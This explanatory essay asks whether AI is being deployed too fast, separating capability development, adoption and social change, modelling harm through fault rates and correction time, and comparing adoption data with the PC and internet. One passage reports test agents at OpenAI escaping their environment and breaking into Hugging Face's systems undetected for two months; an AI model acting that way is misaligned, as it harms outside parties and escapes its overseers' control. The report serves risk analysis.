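# Judging whether AI is being deployed too fast

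## What is being judged, and what would make it a concern

The pace of AI deployment is the speed at which people, firms and governments put artificial intelligence systems to use. These systems include chatbots, tools that write software or screen job applicants, and agents that carry out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision. People began to argue publicly about the pace after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Critics say AI is spreading before anyone can control it. Others reply that it is spreading about as fast as earlier software did, or more slowly. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because people apply the word "fast" to several different things.

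In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained about how slowly AI was being adopted. The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes him on the resistance to "the diffusion, the absorption" of AI into the culture and the economy: "Looking at what's possible, it does feel sort of surprisingly slow." He was speaking at the Cisco AI Summit, a meeting of technology executives, according to Futurism's *Why Oh Why*. Seven months later Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, appeared to ask for the opposite in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

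Altman was talking about adoption, or how readily people and companies take up existing models, while Amodei was talking about development, or how quickly the next models outdo the present ones. Under pacing as Amodei defines it, companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Training and technical progress continue, and customers could still buy more AI every month. Altman evidently saw no conflict, since he posted on the day the essay came out that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", as Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported. Amodei had himself distinguished development from adoption in February, when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*,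 a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives his view of adoption as fast but not infinitely fast.

Commentators often confuse the two. Maney (2026), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins only have themselves to blame*, took Altman's remark as disappointment with "the speed of AI's advancement". Altman had said nearly the opposite, because he thought the models had advanced and the users had not kept up. After Amodei's essay, Emilie Schario, an engineering executive at the software company Anaconda, wondered whether a slowdown would mean no new models or more regulation. She told IT Brew, in *The industry wants AI to slow down*, that she doubted people agreed on what the word meant.

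### Three speeds

At least three speeds are involved: how fast the best models improve (capability development), how fast people put models to use (deployment), and how fast jobs, habits, schools and laws change in response (social change).

You cannot infer one of these speeds from another. Commonwealth Bank's *'We try to think out loud'* (2026) reports a May 2026 interview in which Altman said the models had become "incredibly smart" but economic adoption was "still very early". He said OpenAI's forecasts had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. For example, AI had so far done much less damage to entry-level office work than he once predicted. Outsiders should be wary of inferring the third speed from the first when the head of a leading AI company got it wrong.

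Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument on the gaps between these speeds in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which they define as turning methods into products, and separate both from adoption and diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also hold that benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant to AI's impact.

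Amodei's essay is hard to reconcile with that last step. One of his two reasons for slowing down is that AI has begun to help build its own successors. The other is an incident in July 2026, which *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) summarises. Agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Nobody had deployed those agents, so the incident shows that AI can harm outsiders before customers have the product. But one incident with little damage does not overturn a claim about where risk *mainly* arises, and Amodei's fear that a more capable swarm could do far worse within 6 to 12 months is a forecast.

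Newly developed models can also be deployed widely without any change in adoption figures. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot that already has millions of users, any new fault can reach all of them within days. Slow adoption therefore protects people much less once a product is widely used than while it is finding its first users.

Companies can, in principle, set the speeds of development and deployment separately. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, replied to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The companies that built the models would still be using them internally. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause and set out principles for legislation,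 one of which would restrict this internal use. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei's proposals began with development but now also cover one kind of deployment.

The speed of social change matters most to people who never chose to use AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, quoted in The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, says two economies can end up with the same technology, but in one firms adopt it at a pace the labour market can absorb, while in the other "adoption outruns reallocation capacity" and the social damage is permanent. On this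 view, whether a speed is too fast depends on how well the particular society can adjust. Altman found the economy's inertia surprising in February, but came round to a similar view in August. He said the inertia would make the transition "smoother and slower" and that he was grateful for it, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time Before AI Goes Mainstream* reports.

### The terms

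*Deployment* is putting an AI system to work outside testing, whether for the public, for customers or inside the company that built it. *Adoption*, as defined in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the wider social process by which adoption rises across a population. A company can deploy a product to a billion phones in an afternoon without anyone adopting it. Adoption is also a poor measure of *intensity of use*, meaning how many hours or tasks people give to the technology, because someone who tried a chatbot once and a programmer who runs agents all day both count as adopters.

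*Exposure*, the amount of use in which a fault could do harm, is the more useful quantity for judging danger. Analysts can count it in uses or in person-months, where a person-month is one person using the system for a month. Exposure rises when more people adopt the system, when existing users use it more, or when they give it a new kind of task. A *high-stakes use* is one in which a single error can end a life, take away someone's liberty or livelihood, or shut down a critical service. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend and running part of a power grid.

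A critic of the present pace has to show *unmanaged risk*, which is risk that grows faster than the ability to notice, limit or repair the harm. Torreggiani and colleagues similarly argue that fear of losing a competitive advantage cannot justify rapid adoption unless safeguards keep pace. There are signs that in many firms they do not. IT Brew cites a survey by ABBYY, a software vendor, in which six in ten US companies said they were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. Because that survey records impressions and was collected by a vendor, a second one in the same article, by the accountants Ernst & Young, is more telling. In it, 47% of US AI leaders said their organisation had actually bypassed its own AI governance process for an urgent deployment. Neither survey shows how much harm followed.

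### From use to harm

Four quantities connect the spread of a system to the damage it does.

- The amount of use, which is where the pace of deployment comes in.
- The fault rate: the share of uses in which the system fails in a way that could do harm.
- The severity of each fault, from a moment's annoyance to a death.
- The correction time, which runs from the first harm to an effective remedy. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the system, decide what to do and carry out the repair.

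If use holds steady, the expected harm before the remedy is roughly the product of these four quantities. Growing use increases the expected harm because more uses occur before the remedy arrives.

Correction time is the easiest of the four to leave out, and it can be long even when the engineers are experts. Torreggiani and colleagues relate OpenAI's own account that the agents in the Hugging Face case first opened unauthorised channels in May. The company took about two months just to detect the activity, which it did in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

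An invented example shows how much the later links matter. Two organisations start using the same language model in the same week. An online shop uses it to answer customers who ask when their parcel will arrive. A group of hospitals uses it to turn doctors' letters into medication lists for patients going home. Each organisation uses the model 10,000 times a week for the first four weeks, 20,000 times a week for the next four and 40,000 times a week for the last four. In both places the model makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 uses.

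In the shop, a mistake is a wrong delivery date. It costs about $5 in apologies and refunds, customers complain at once, and the shop fixes the problem within a day. In the hospitals, a mistake is a missing drug or a wrong dose, and one in 20 of these seriously injures the patient. The injured patients fall ill at home, weeks apart and under different doctors, so it takes twelve weeks for anyone to connect the cases and correct the system. In a third case, the same hospitals check 100 lists a day against the original letters. With one mistake per 1,000 lists, they find an error about every ten days. The repair takes a few more days, so the correction time falls to two weeks.

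| Setting | Correction time | Uses before the remedy | Faults | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 1 day | about 1,400 | 1 or 2 | under $10 |
| Hospitals, no check | 12 weeks | 280,000 | 280 | 14 patients seriously injured |
| Hospitals, daily check | 2 weeks | 20,000 | 20 | 1 patient seriously injured |

Use grows at the same rate in all three rows. This growth hardly matters in the shop, because the remedy arrives long before use doubles. It matters a great deal in the unchecked hospitals, where 14 patients are injured over twelve weeks. Six would have been injured if use had stayed at 10,000 a week, so growth accounts for the other eight. The daily check prevents 13 of the 14 injuries without changing the model or its fault rate.

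In CRN Asia's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026), Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud computing business, compares deploying AI to crossing a canyon on a board. People crawl across a bare board, but they can run if it has handrails and walls. Garman sells software that restricts what AI agents may do, so he has an interest in making this comparison. The arithmetic still supports him, provided such safeguards work.

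The chain fits some harms better than others. A worker who loses a job because the AI performs well has not been harmed by a fault, so the loss won't appear in any fault rate. Levy Yeyati's argument is about this kind of harm. The comparison of speeds still applies, but the time displaced workers need to find other work replaces correction time.

### Two inferences that fail

The argument "It is spreading fast, so it is dangerous" jumps from the first link of the chain to the conclusion and skips the other three links. The shop in the example is a counterexample. Speed can even help, since a fault that occurs once in a million uses will probably stay hidden until there have been about a million uses, and wide use gets there sooner. Whether finding the fault sooner justifies the faster spread depends on how bad the fault is and whether anyone can undo it. Public unease does not fill the gap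 in the argument either. In a US poll that The Irish Times cites, 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, 30% thought the pace about right and 6% too slow. A government has good reason to care about that result, but the poll measures how people feel about the pace, not faults or repairs.

A normal pace of adoption doesn't show that AI is safe, just as a fast one doesn't show that it is dangerous. A growth curve measures how much AI is used, not the effects of that use. A modest average across the economy can also hide a hospital group or welfare office that has adopted AI very quickly. And normal technologies have hurt many people. Deadly explosions of steam boilers, for example, remained frequent into the early 1900s, as Torreggiani and colleagues note, citing the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz.

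Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but they do not infer from this that it is safe. They also count electricity as normal, expect AI to cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies caused, including inequality, and call for regulation wherever new high-consequence uses appear. To infer that AI is safe because it is normal, someone would have to show that AI systems fail no more often or more seriously than the software they resemble, and that people can fix the failures as quickly.

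## Measuring how fast AI is being put to use

Nobody measures exposure directly, because no single organisation knows how often people use AI systems, what they use them for, and whether anyone checks the results. Analysts use substitutes instead. From shallowest to deepest, these are: access to AI, having ever used it, weekly use, daily use, the share of working hours spent with it, the money spent on it, and the tasks people hand over without reviewing each step. The shallow measures are the easiest to collect, and in the United States they are rising at a moderate pace. The deeper measures come closer to exposure. Data on them are patchy, but several of the available series show much faster growth.

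### Counting users

A person has *access* if they could use an AI tool whenever they wanted to. Analysts infer access from downloads, accounts and subscriptions. People downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025, according to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Some of those people never opened the app again. Subscription counts can miss people who have access. One index tracks the share of US businesses that pay for AI tools, but many workers bring their own. In a poll for the same article, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, while about 18% said their employer gave them a chatbot. Another 18% weren't sure.

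Polls that ask whether people have *ever used* AI still count someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave up, so the share who say yes can hardly fall over time. Records of actual use can have the opposite fault of leaving out people who quit. For the ChatGPT usage series listed in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, 5,000 US panelists shared their ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to December 2025. These histories have the advantage of not relying on memory. But only people who used ChatGPT in 2026 could take part, so anyone who used it heavily in 2023 and then quit is missing. The series probably overstates growth because it leaves out more of the early use than of the late use.

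*Weekly use* excludes people who tried AI once and stopped. In March 2026, half of Americans said they had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). Ipsos ran the poll with Epoch AI on a panel it recruits by sampling home addresses, so AI enthusiasts cannot volunteer for it. Respondents may still not recognise AI built into other software.

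Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a November 2025 poll conducted with Epoch AI, 38.9% of US registered voters said they used AI tools once or twice a week or more. Yet Epoch AI reports in the same article that 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. People apparently report less use when asked about their habits than when asked about the past week. Epoch AI started a monthly tracker in October 2026, with 2,015 adults in the first wave. Its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that changes in the tracker's questions may affect comparisons with the March and July polls.

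AI companies can count weekly users from their own records, but each sees only its own customers. Outsiders sometimes use web traffic instead, which can badly understate growth. ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch AI suspects that people had moved to the phone app, which the traffic data leave out.

For *daily use*, the best overview is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, part of the lab's Adoption Monitor, which brings together several surveys. It reports that in May 2026, 62% of US adults said they used generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) at work or at home. Nearly 90% of these users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day, which is roughly 55% and 15% of all adults. The adoption rate for the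 same month can therefore be given as 62% or 15%, depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Even the daily figure doesn't show how intensively people use it.

### Why two US figures differ by a factor of two

Microsoft's estimate of generative AI use in the United States is about half of Stanford's. In *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population and 31.3% of America's used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, the figures are 18.8% for the world, as the journalist Goron reports in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*, and 33.0% for the United States, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. The second-quarter US figure is the one to compare with Stanford's 62%, which is for May.

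Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, meaning data that software automatically sends back about how people use it, rather than from surveys. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft counts people as users if they visited any of 19 AI tools even once, based mainly on activity on Windows desktops and tablets. It then scales the result up to the whole population, adjusting for how common such devices are in each country, how much internet use happens on phones, and how many people share data with Microsoft. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind a month, which excludes people who rarely use the computer, whether or not they are keen on AI.

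Several obvious explanations for the gap don't work:

- The period makes the puzzle worse. Ipsos found 50% for a single week in March, while Microsoft found 31.3% for the whole quarter that contained it. More people should use AI at some point in three months than in one week.
- Age does not help either. Microsoft covers people aged 15 to 64, and Ipsos covers all adults. In Epoch AI's 2025 poll only about 34% of people aged 65 and over had used AI in the past week, so including them lowers the Ipsos figure.
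- Chance is far too small. The margin of error in the March poll was 2.2 percentage points, according to Ipsos (2026). Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February, had a margin of 1.6 points.

The remaining gap between Microsoft's estimates and the surveys comes from use that Microsoft cannot see and use that respondents imagine or define broadly. Microsoft's estimates only partly capture Apple devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft also scales up its estimate to account for phones, based on how much people use them for the internet in general. If people favor their phones more for chatbots than for other things, the estimate is too low, and the shift to the ChatGPT app suggests that many do. Some survey respondents may also count an AI summary that appeared above their search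 results. Epoch AI's October poll listed an invented service to catch people who weren't paying attention, and nobody chose it. This is evidence against careless answers, but it doesn't rule out honest mistakes about when or how often someone used a real service.

The survey figure is probably closer to the true share of Americans who use AI at all. Microsoft's figure is more useful for tracking one country from quarter to quarter, because the method stays roughly the same. Its country rankings need more careful reading. The United States ranked only 21st in the first quarter, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1%, which may be partly because Apple devices are popular among Americans. Data for Russia, Iran and China are also limited.

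### The adoption curve

The share of people who use a new technology, such as the personal computer or the internet, usually follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly while few people know the technology, then quickly as users show it to others, and slowly again once most of the people who want it have it. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

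Here A is the share of people who use the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use it. The midpoint t₀ is when A reaches half the ceiling, r determines how steep the curve is, and e is about 2.718. While A is far below the ceiling, it grows almost exponentially and doubles about every 0.69/r years. Growth in percent equals r × (1 − A/K) at any moment, so it declines along the whole curve, while growth in percentage points rises until the midpoint and then falls.

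Suppose the ceiling is 80%, the midpoint comes in year 5 and r is 0.69 a year. The table shows five separate years on this curve.

| Period | Share using it | Gain in percentage points | Growth in percent | Doubling time at that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to 1 | 2.4% to 4.7% | 2.3 | 94% | 1.0 years |
| Year 2 to 3 | 8.9% to 16.0% | 7.1 | 80% | 1.2 years |
| Year 4 to 5 | 26.7% to 40.0% | 13.3 | 50% | 1.7 years |
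| Year 5 to 6 | 40.0% to 53.3% | 13.3 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| Year 7 to 8 | 64.0% to 71.1% | 7.1 | 11% | 6.6 years |

In year 6, an alarmed commentator could correctly write that the technology had gained 13 percentage points in twelve months, nearly six times the first year's gain, while a relaxed one could correctly write that its growth rate had fallen from 94% to 33%. The doubling time in the last row is meaningless because a share of 64% cannot double.

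The same is true of real figures. Between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's estimate of AI use rose by 6.1 points in the United Arab Emirates and 6.4 points in South Korea. But the Emirates started from 64.0% and South Korea from 30.7%, so the number of users grew by about 10% in the Emirates and 21% in South Korea. ChatGPT gained roughly 50 million weekly users a month in the first half of 2025, which was about 12% a month when it had 400 million users and about 6% when it approached 800 million. Worldwide, AI use rose by one point in a quarter, from 17.8% to 18.8%. That is an annual growth rate of about 24%, which would double use in a little over three years if it continued.

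Early on, comparing the doubling time with the correction time helps in judging danger. Multiplying the gain in percentage points by the population gives how many more people a fault could reach.

Estimating a young technology's ceiling by fitting an S-curve to early data is mostly guesswork. Suppose a second technology starts at the same 2.4% with the same r, but has a ceiling of 40% instead of 80%. After two years its share is 8.2%, compared with 8.9% for the first, a difference too small for an ordinary poll to detect. After eight years the shares are 38% and 71%.

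Companies may already be near the top of one such curve, at least for generative AI. The newest evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of senior executives by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports its results for May to July 2026 from the US, the UK, Germany, Australia, Canada, Mexico and South Africa. US firms report the most adoption, and firms in Mexico and South Africa the least. Over the next three years, only 4% of firms on net expect to move from using no AI to using some. Firms in most of the countries forecast a fall in generative AI adoption, but expect to use more robotics and more machine learning for data processing.

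These forecasts are weak evidence that AI use in firms will level off. Executives' yes-or-no answers don't capture increased use at firms that already use AI. Executives may also not know how their staff use chatbots on private accounts.

### Hours and money

Existing users also do more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. It used a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. The records end in May, so the six-month figures cover only people who joined in the first weeks of that window. OpenAI also left out anyone who sent no messages in their first 28 days. The sample covers individual plans, and OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* that data on these plans probably understates business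 and technical use because it excludes company accounts and Codex, its coding agent.

The *share of working hours* spent using AI would distinguish occasional users from people who work with it all day. Researchers can ask workers for an estimate or calculate the share from product logs. But surveys disagree even on how many people use AI for work. Stanford's monitor includes one series that has recently fallen and two that are still rising towards 50% of workers. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* gives a similar figure for March 2026, but only among employed people who already use AI, so the share of all workers is much smaller.

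Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, are at the far end, spending an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. That is half of a normal working week, but these are people who chose a specialised tool. Hours also become harder to interpret as agents improve, because the time people spend with AI can fall while their exposure to it rises. A programmer may spend a minute typing an instruction and then go to lunch while the agent works for an hour.

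*Spending* reflects both how many people use AI and how much each of them uses. Analysts estimate it from company accounts, leaked or published revenue figures, and subscription data. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by nearly half, from $13 billion in August 2025 to about $19 billion in mid-December. Between the summer and November, the share of US voters who used AI at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% to 38.9%. OpenAI earns money worldwide, so the two series don't match exactly, but new American users clearly explain little of the growth.

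Revenue leaves out everyone who uses a free version. It also depends on prices. If the price of an answer halves and people ask for twice as many, spending stays the same while exposure doubles. Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by valuing coding agent use at list prices. By that measure, use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month.

### Work that people hand over

Statisticians count someone who used a chatbot in 2023 and someone who uses an agent in 2026 alike as AI users. The chatbot answered a question and the user decided what to do with the answer, while the agent can write a program, test it and submit it before anyone looks at it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length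 is the time skilled people need to do them.

A flat user count can hide a large change in exposure. In a hypothetical firm, 1,000 employees each give a model 20 tasks a week and check 19 of the results, which leaves 1,000 unchecked results a week. A year later, the same employees each give agents 60 tasks a week and check half of the results. The firm now has 30,000 unchecked results a week, although its adoption rate hasn't changed.

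Software development has seen growth on roughly this scale. On GitHub, a platform for sharing code, programmers propose changes to a project through pull requests. Microsoft reports that AI agents were involved in about 83,000 pull requests in May 2025 and about 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase that amounts to doubling about every two months. This growth started from a small base, so it should be treated with the same caution as the first row of the table above. Total code uploads to GitHub rose by 78% in a year. The number of AI users grew far more slowly, from 15.1% of the world's working-age population in the first half of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026.

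Anthropic has the longest public record of how much people delegate to AI. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its model Claude, uses a classifier (an AI model that sorts text into categories) to label conversations as automated or assisted. In *automated* use, the person asks for a finished result, such as a translation, and then adds little or only sends back corrections. In *assisted* use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the person learns something, develops a piece of work with Claude, or asks for feedback on their own work.

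*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that delegation rose quickly at first. The share of conversations with Claude in which people handed over a complete task grew from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Automated use of all kinds reached 49%, although an older classifier gave 45% for the same data. When businesses connected their own software directly to Claude, 77% of the use was automated.

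Assisted use in chat then rose back to just over half of conversations by November 2025, Anthropic found. In February 2026 it rose slightly again, both in chat and in the traffic from businesses' software (Anthropic, 2026). Taken alone, these numbers suggest that people had stopped handing over a growing share of their work to AI.

The June 2026 edition suggests that delegation can stall in chat and still grow overall, as people move to products where they delegate more. Anthropic (2026) writes that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks carried out by agents, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Its researchers rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of the difference arose because people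 delegated more when doing the same kind of task. To produce a blog post, the typical user of chat or Cowork went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical Claude Code user wrote a single prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when the researchers compared only sessions that ran on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, so the product seems to matter more than the model.

These measures all record how people give work to AI, but not whether they check the output. Someone may read a blog post written from one prompt five times before publishing it, and someone who revised a draft 13 times may have corrected only the tone. In a July 2026 poll, Ipsos (2026) asked working Americans how much they edit what AI produces and which tasks they give to AI instead of to other people. Those questions come closer to measuring exposure than a count of prompts does, though a worker who rewrites a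 report's sentences has not necessarily checked its figures.

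## Comparing AI with earlier software and other technologies

People who call the spread of AI fast or normal are usually comparing it with the personal computer and the internet. Generative AI reached more people in its first two years than either did. Part of that lead depends on the choice of starting dates, and part exists because people didn't need a new machine to use AI. Other software delivered over existing networks has sometimes spread even faster, and its record suggests that speed alone is a poor guide to how much harm follows.

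### AI, the PC and the internet

The best data come from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which reports a survey designed for comparison with old government data on computers. In October 1984 the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly labour survey, began to ask people whether they directly used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. In 2001 it added a question about using the internet at any location. Bick, Blandin and Deming copied this wording as closely as they could. They defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples, and then asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They asked the same question about use outside the job.

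The economists surveyed 5,014 people in August 2024 and 5,329 in November, all aged 18 to 64. The respondents came from a commercial online panel of about 15 million members, which is not a random sample of the country. The survey company recruited people to match the population by age, sex, education, income and other traits. The economists then weighted the answers to match the government survey on traits including occupation.

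An online panel could still attract people who like technology. Bick and colleagues therefore asked the same questions in a second online survey in December, where 40.7% of respondents used generative AI, compared with 39.6% in their own survey. They also compared their results with a February 2024 poll by the Pew Research Center, which draws its sample from postal addresses and includes people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% six to nine months later, so their panel does not seem unusually keen on technology.

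The comparison counts years from each technology's arrival on the mass market: the release of the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of working-age adults used generative AI. PC use was 20% after three years and took until year 22 to reach 70%. Internet use was 20% after two years and 60% after seven. AI's lead over the PC came entirely from use outside work, where 34% of adults used AI but only 5% had used a PC at the comparable point. At work the two were about level, at 27% for AI and 25% for the PC.

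These figures come from the February 2025 revision of the working paper. The 2026 version in the journal *Management Science*, also called *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, has higher figures from the same surveys.

| US, late 2024 | Working paper (February 2025) | *Management Science* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 39.6% | 45% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 26.5% | 31% to 33% |
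| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 23% | 27% |
| Share of all work hours | 1% to 5% | 1% to 7% |
| Adoption at work compared with the PC | as fast | faster |

The figures rose because of an experiment in August 2025. The original questionnaire first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who said no could skip the rest. Bick and colleagues gave this version to one random group and sent another straight to the question about use. In the first group, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. In the online appendix, they suggest that some people said they hadn't heard of it because they expected fewer questions if they did so. The economists reweighted the 2024 answers accordingly, which added 5 to 6 percentage points to the share of users.

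This correction assumes that people dodged the question as often in 2024 as in 2025, which is probably true. The share who said they had heard of generative AI was almost the same in August 2024 as a year later, although use rose by ten points and real awareness is unlikely to have stayed flat. The 1984 survey also opened with the question about use, so the correction makes the comparison with the PC fairer. The comparisons below use the 2026 figures, which are better, unless they name the working paper.

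The economists were slow to change their comparison with the PC. An October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* already included the 45% figure but still called adoption at work "as fast as" the PC's. "Faster" is more accurate, because AI was at least six percentage points ahead despite having had one year less to spread.

### When to start the clock

Bick and colleagues measure PC adoption from the release of the IBM PC in 1981, although three popular home computers, among them the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. They say in a footnote that they chose their dates partly on the basis of answers from ChatGPT. That is an odd method, but the dates are conventional, and, as they also note there, starting in 1977 would make PC adoption look slower and AI's lead larger.

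The old survey also overstates early PC use, because it asked about computers of any kind. Many office workers already used terminals connected to a mainframe before 1981, so some of the 25% who used a computer for work in 1984 were not using a PC.

AI's start could also be dated earlier, to mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Generative AI would then have taken more than four years to reach 45%. The internet was at about 38% at the same age, if its use rose evenly between the second year and the seventh, so AI would still be ahead, but only by a few points. Anyone who uses an earlier start for AI should also use one for the internet, which universities had used long before 1995.

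Technologies can also be compared without launch dates, by how quickly use grew once they had caught on. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly data, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 44.6% of working-age adults used generative AI in the third quarter of 2024. The figure for August 2026, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, is 60.8%, a gain of about 8 points a year. Internet use also grew by 8 points a year, from 20% to 60% in five years, while PC use grew by fewer than 3. The internet data include children and the elderly, so among working-age adults the internet may well have spread faster than AI is spreading now. On this measure, AI is spreading about as fast as the internet did and three times as fast as the PC did, so AI differs from the internet in its faster start.

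The recent trend at work is less clear. According to the tracker, AI use at work reached about 44% in a third of the time the PC needed. Yet the tracker's figure for August 2026 is 40.5%, down from the 45.2% that Bick, Blandin and Deming give for the second quarter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. One low reading is weak evidence of a decline, and the series also dipped in late 2024 before it recovered. But a fall would not be surprising, because a firm that has paid for a PC has a reason to keep using it, while an employee can drop a free chatbot without losing money.

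### Light use and a low price

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison between AI and PC adoption ignores how many hours people use each technology and how much more a PC cost. They think it is quite possible that AI has spread much more slowly than the PC once these are included.

Nobody can settle the point about hours directly, because the 1984 survey didn't record how long people used their computers. Bick and colleagues did ask how long people used AI, but only in broad ranges. For example, a person who worked 40 hours over five days might report using AI on several of those days, for 15 to 60 minutes each day. That amounts to between half an hour (two days of 15 minutes) and four hours (four days of an hour), or 1.3% to 10% of their work hours. Adding up such ranges and counting non-users as zero gives the 1% to 7% of all work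 hours in the table.

The middle of the range for AI is 4% of work hours. If a quarter of workers used a computer in 1984, they would have matched that by spending about 16% of their work time on it, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Secretaries with word processors and airline clerks at terminals surely spent more. Matching even the tracker's August 2026 figure of 5.3% would have taken each computer user only eight or nine hours a week. So Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about work, but they are probably wrong about life outside it, where the early PC had so few users that matching AI would have required each to spend about seven times as long on it as the average AI user spends on AI.

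Now that agents work unattended, hours of use are a better measure of a tool's place in the economy than of its risk. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow", meaning that people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that in most of these fewer than half of the workers do so. The phrase describes how many people use AI, not how long they use it or how much they trust it.

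The objection about price is correct, and it matters for judging benefit. The IBM PC cost about $1,600 in 1981, even without a disk drive or a screen. Someone who paid that much expected a lot from it, whereas someone who types a question into a free chatbot may only be curious. Equal adoption therefore doesn't imply equal benefit, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge. But there is no reason to adjust for price when judging danger, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not the user paid for it, and the low price is one reason so many people are exposed.

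Because of the price of a PC, an employee in 1984 could also rarely get one at work without a manager's approval. With AI, employees often start using it before their employer adopts it. The working paper cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by February 2024. Later that year, more than a quarter of workers used it for their job every week. The two figures come from surveys that define use differently and were taken months apart, but the gap is large enough to suggest that employees at many firms were using AI before anyone had decided to introduce it.

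### Everything spreads faster than it used to

New technologies might now spread faster than older ones did, in which case AI's speed would not be unusual. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* tests this with data on household technologies from electricity to the microwave oven. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. According to the trend line, the time to reach 70% fell from around 40 years for technologies introduced in 1900 to around 17 years for those introduced in 2000.

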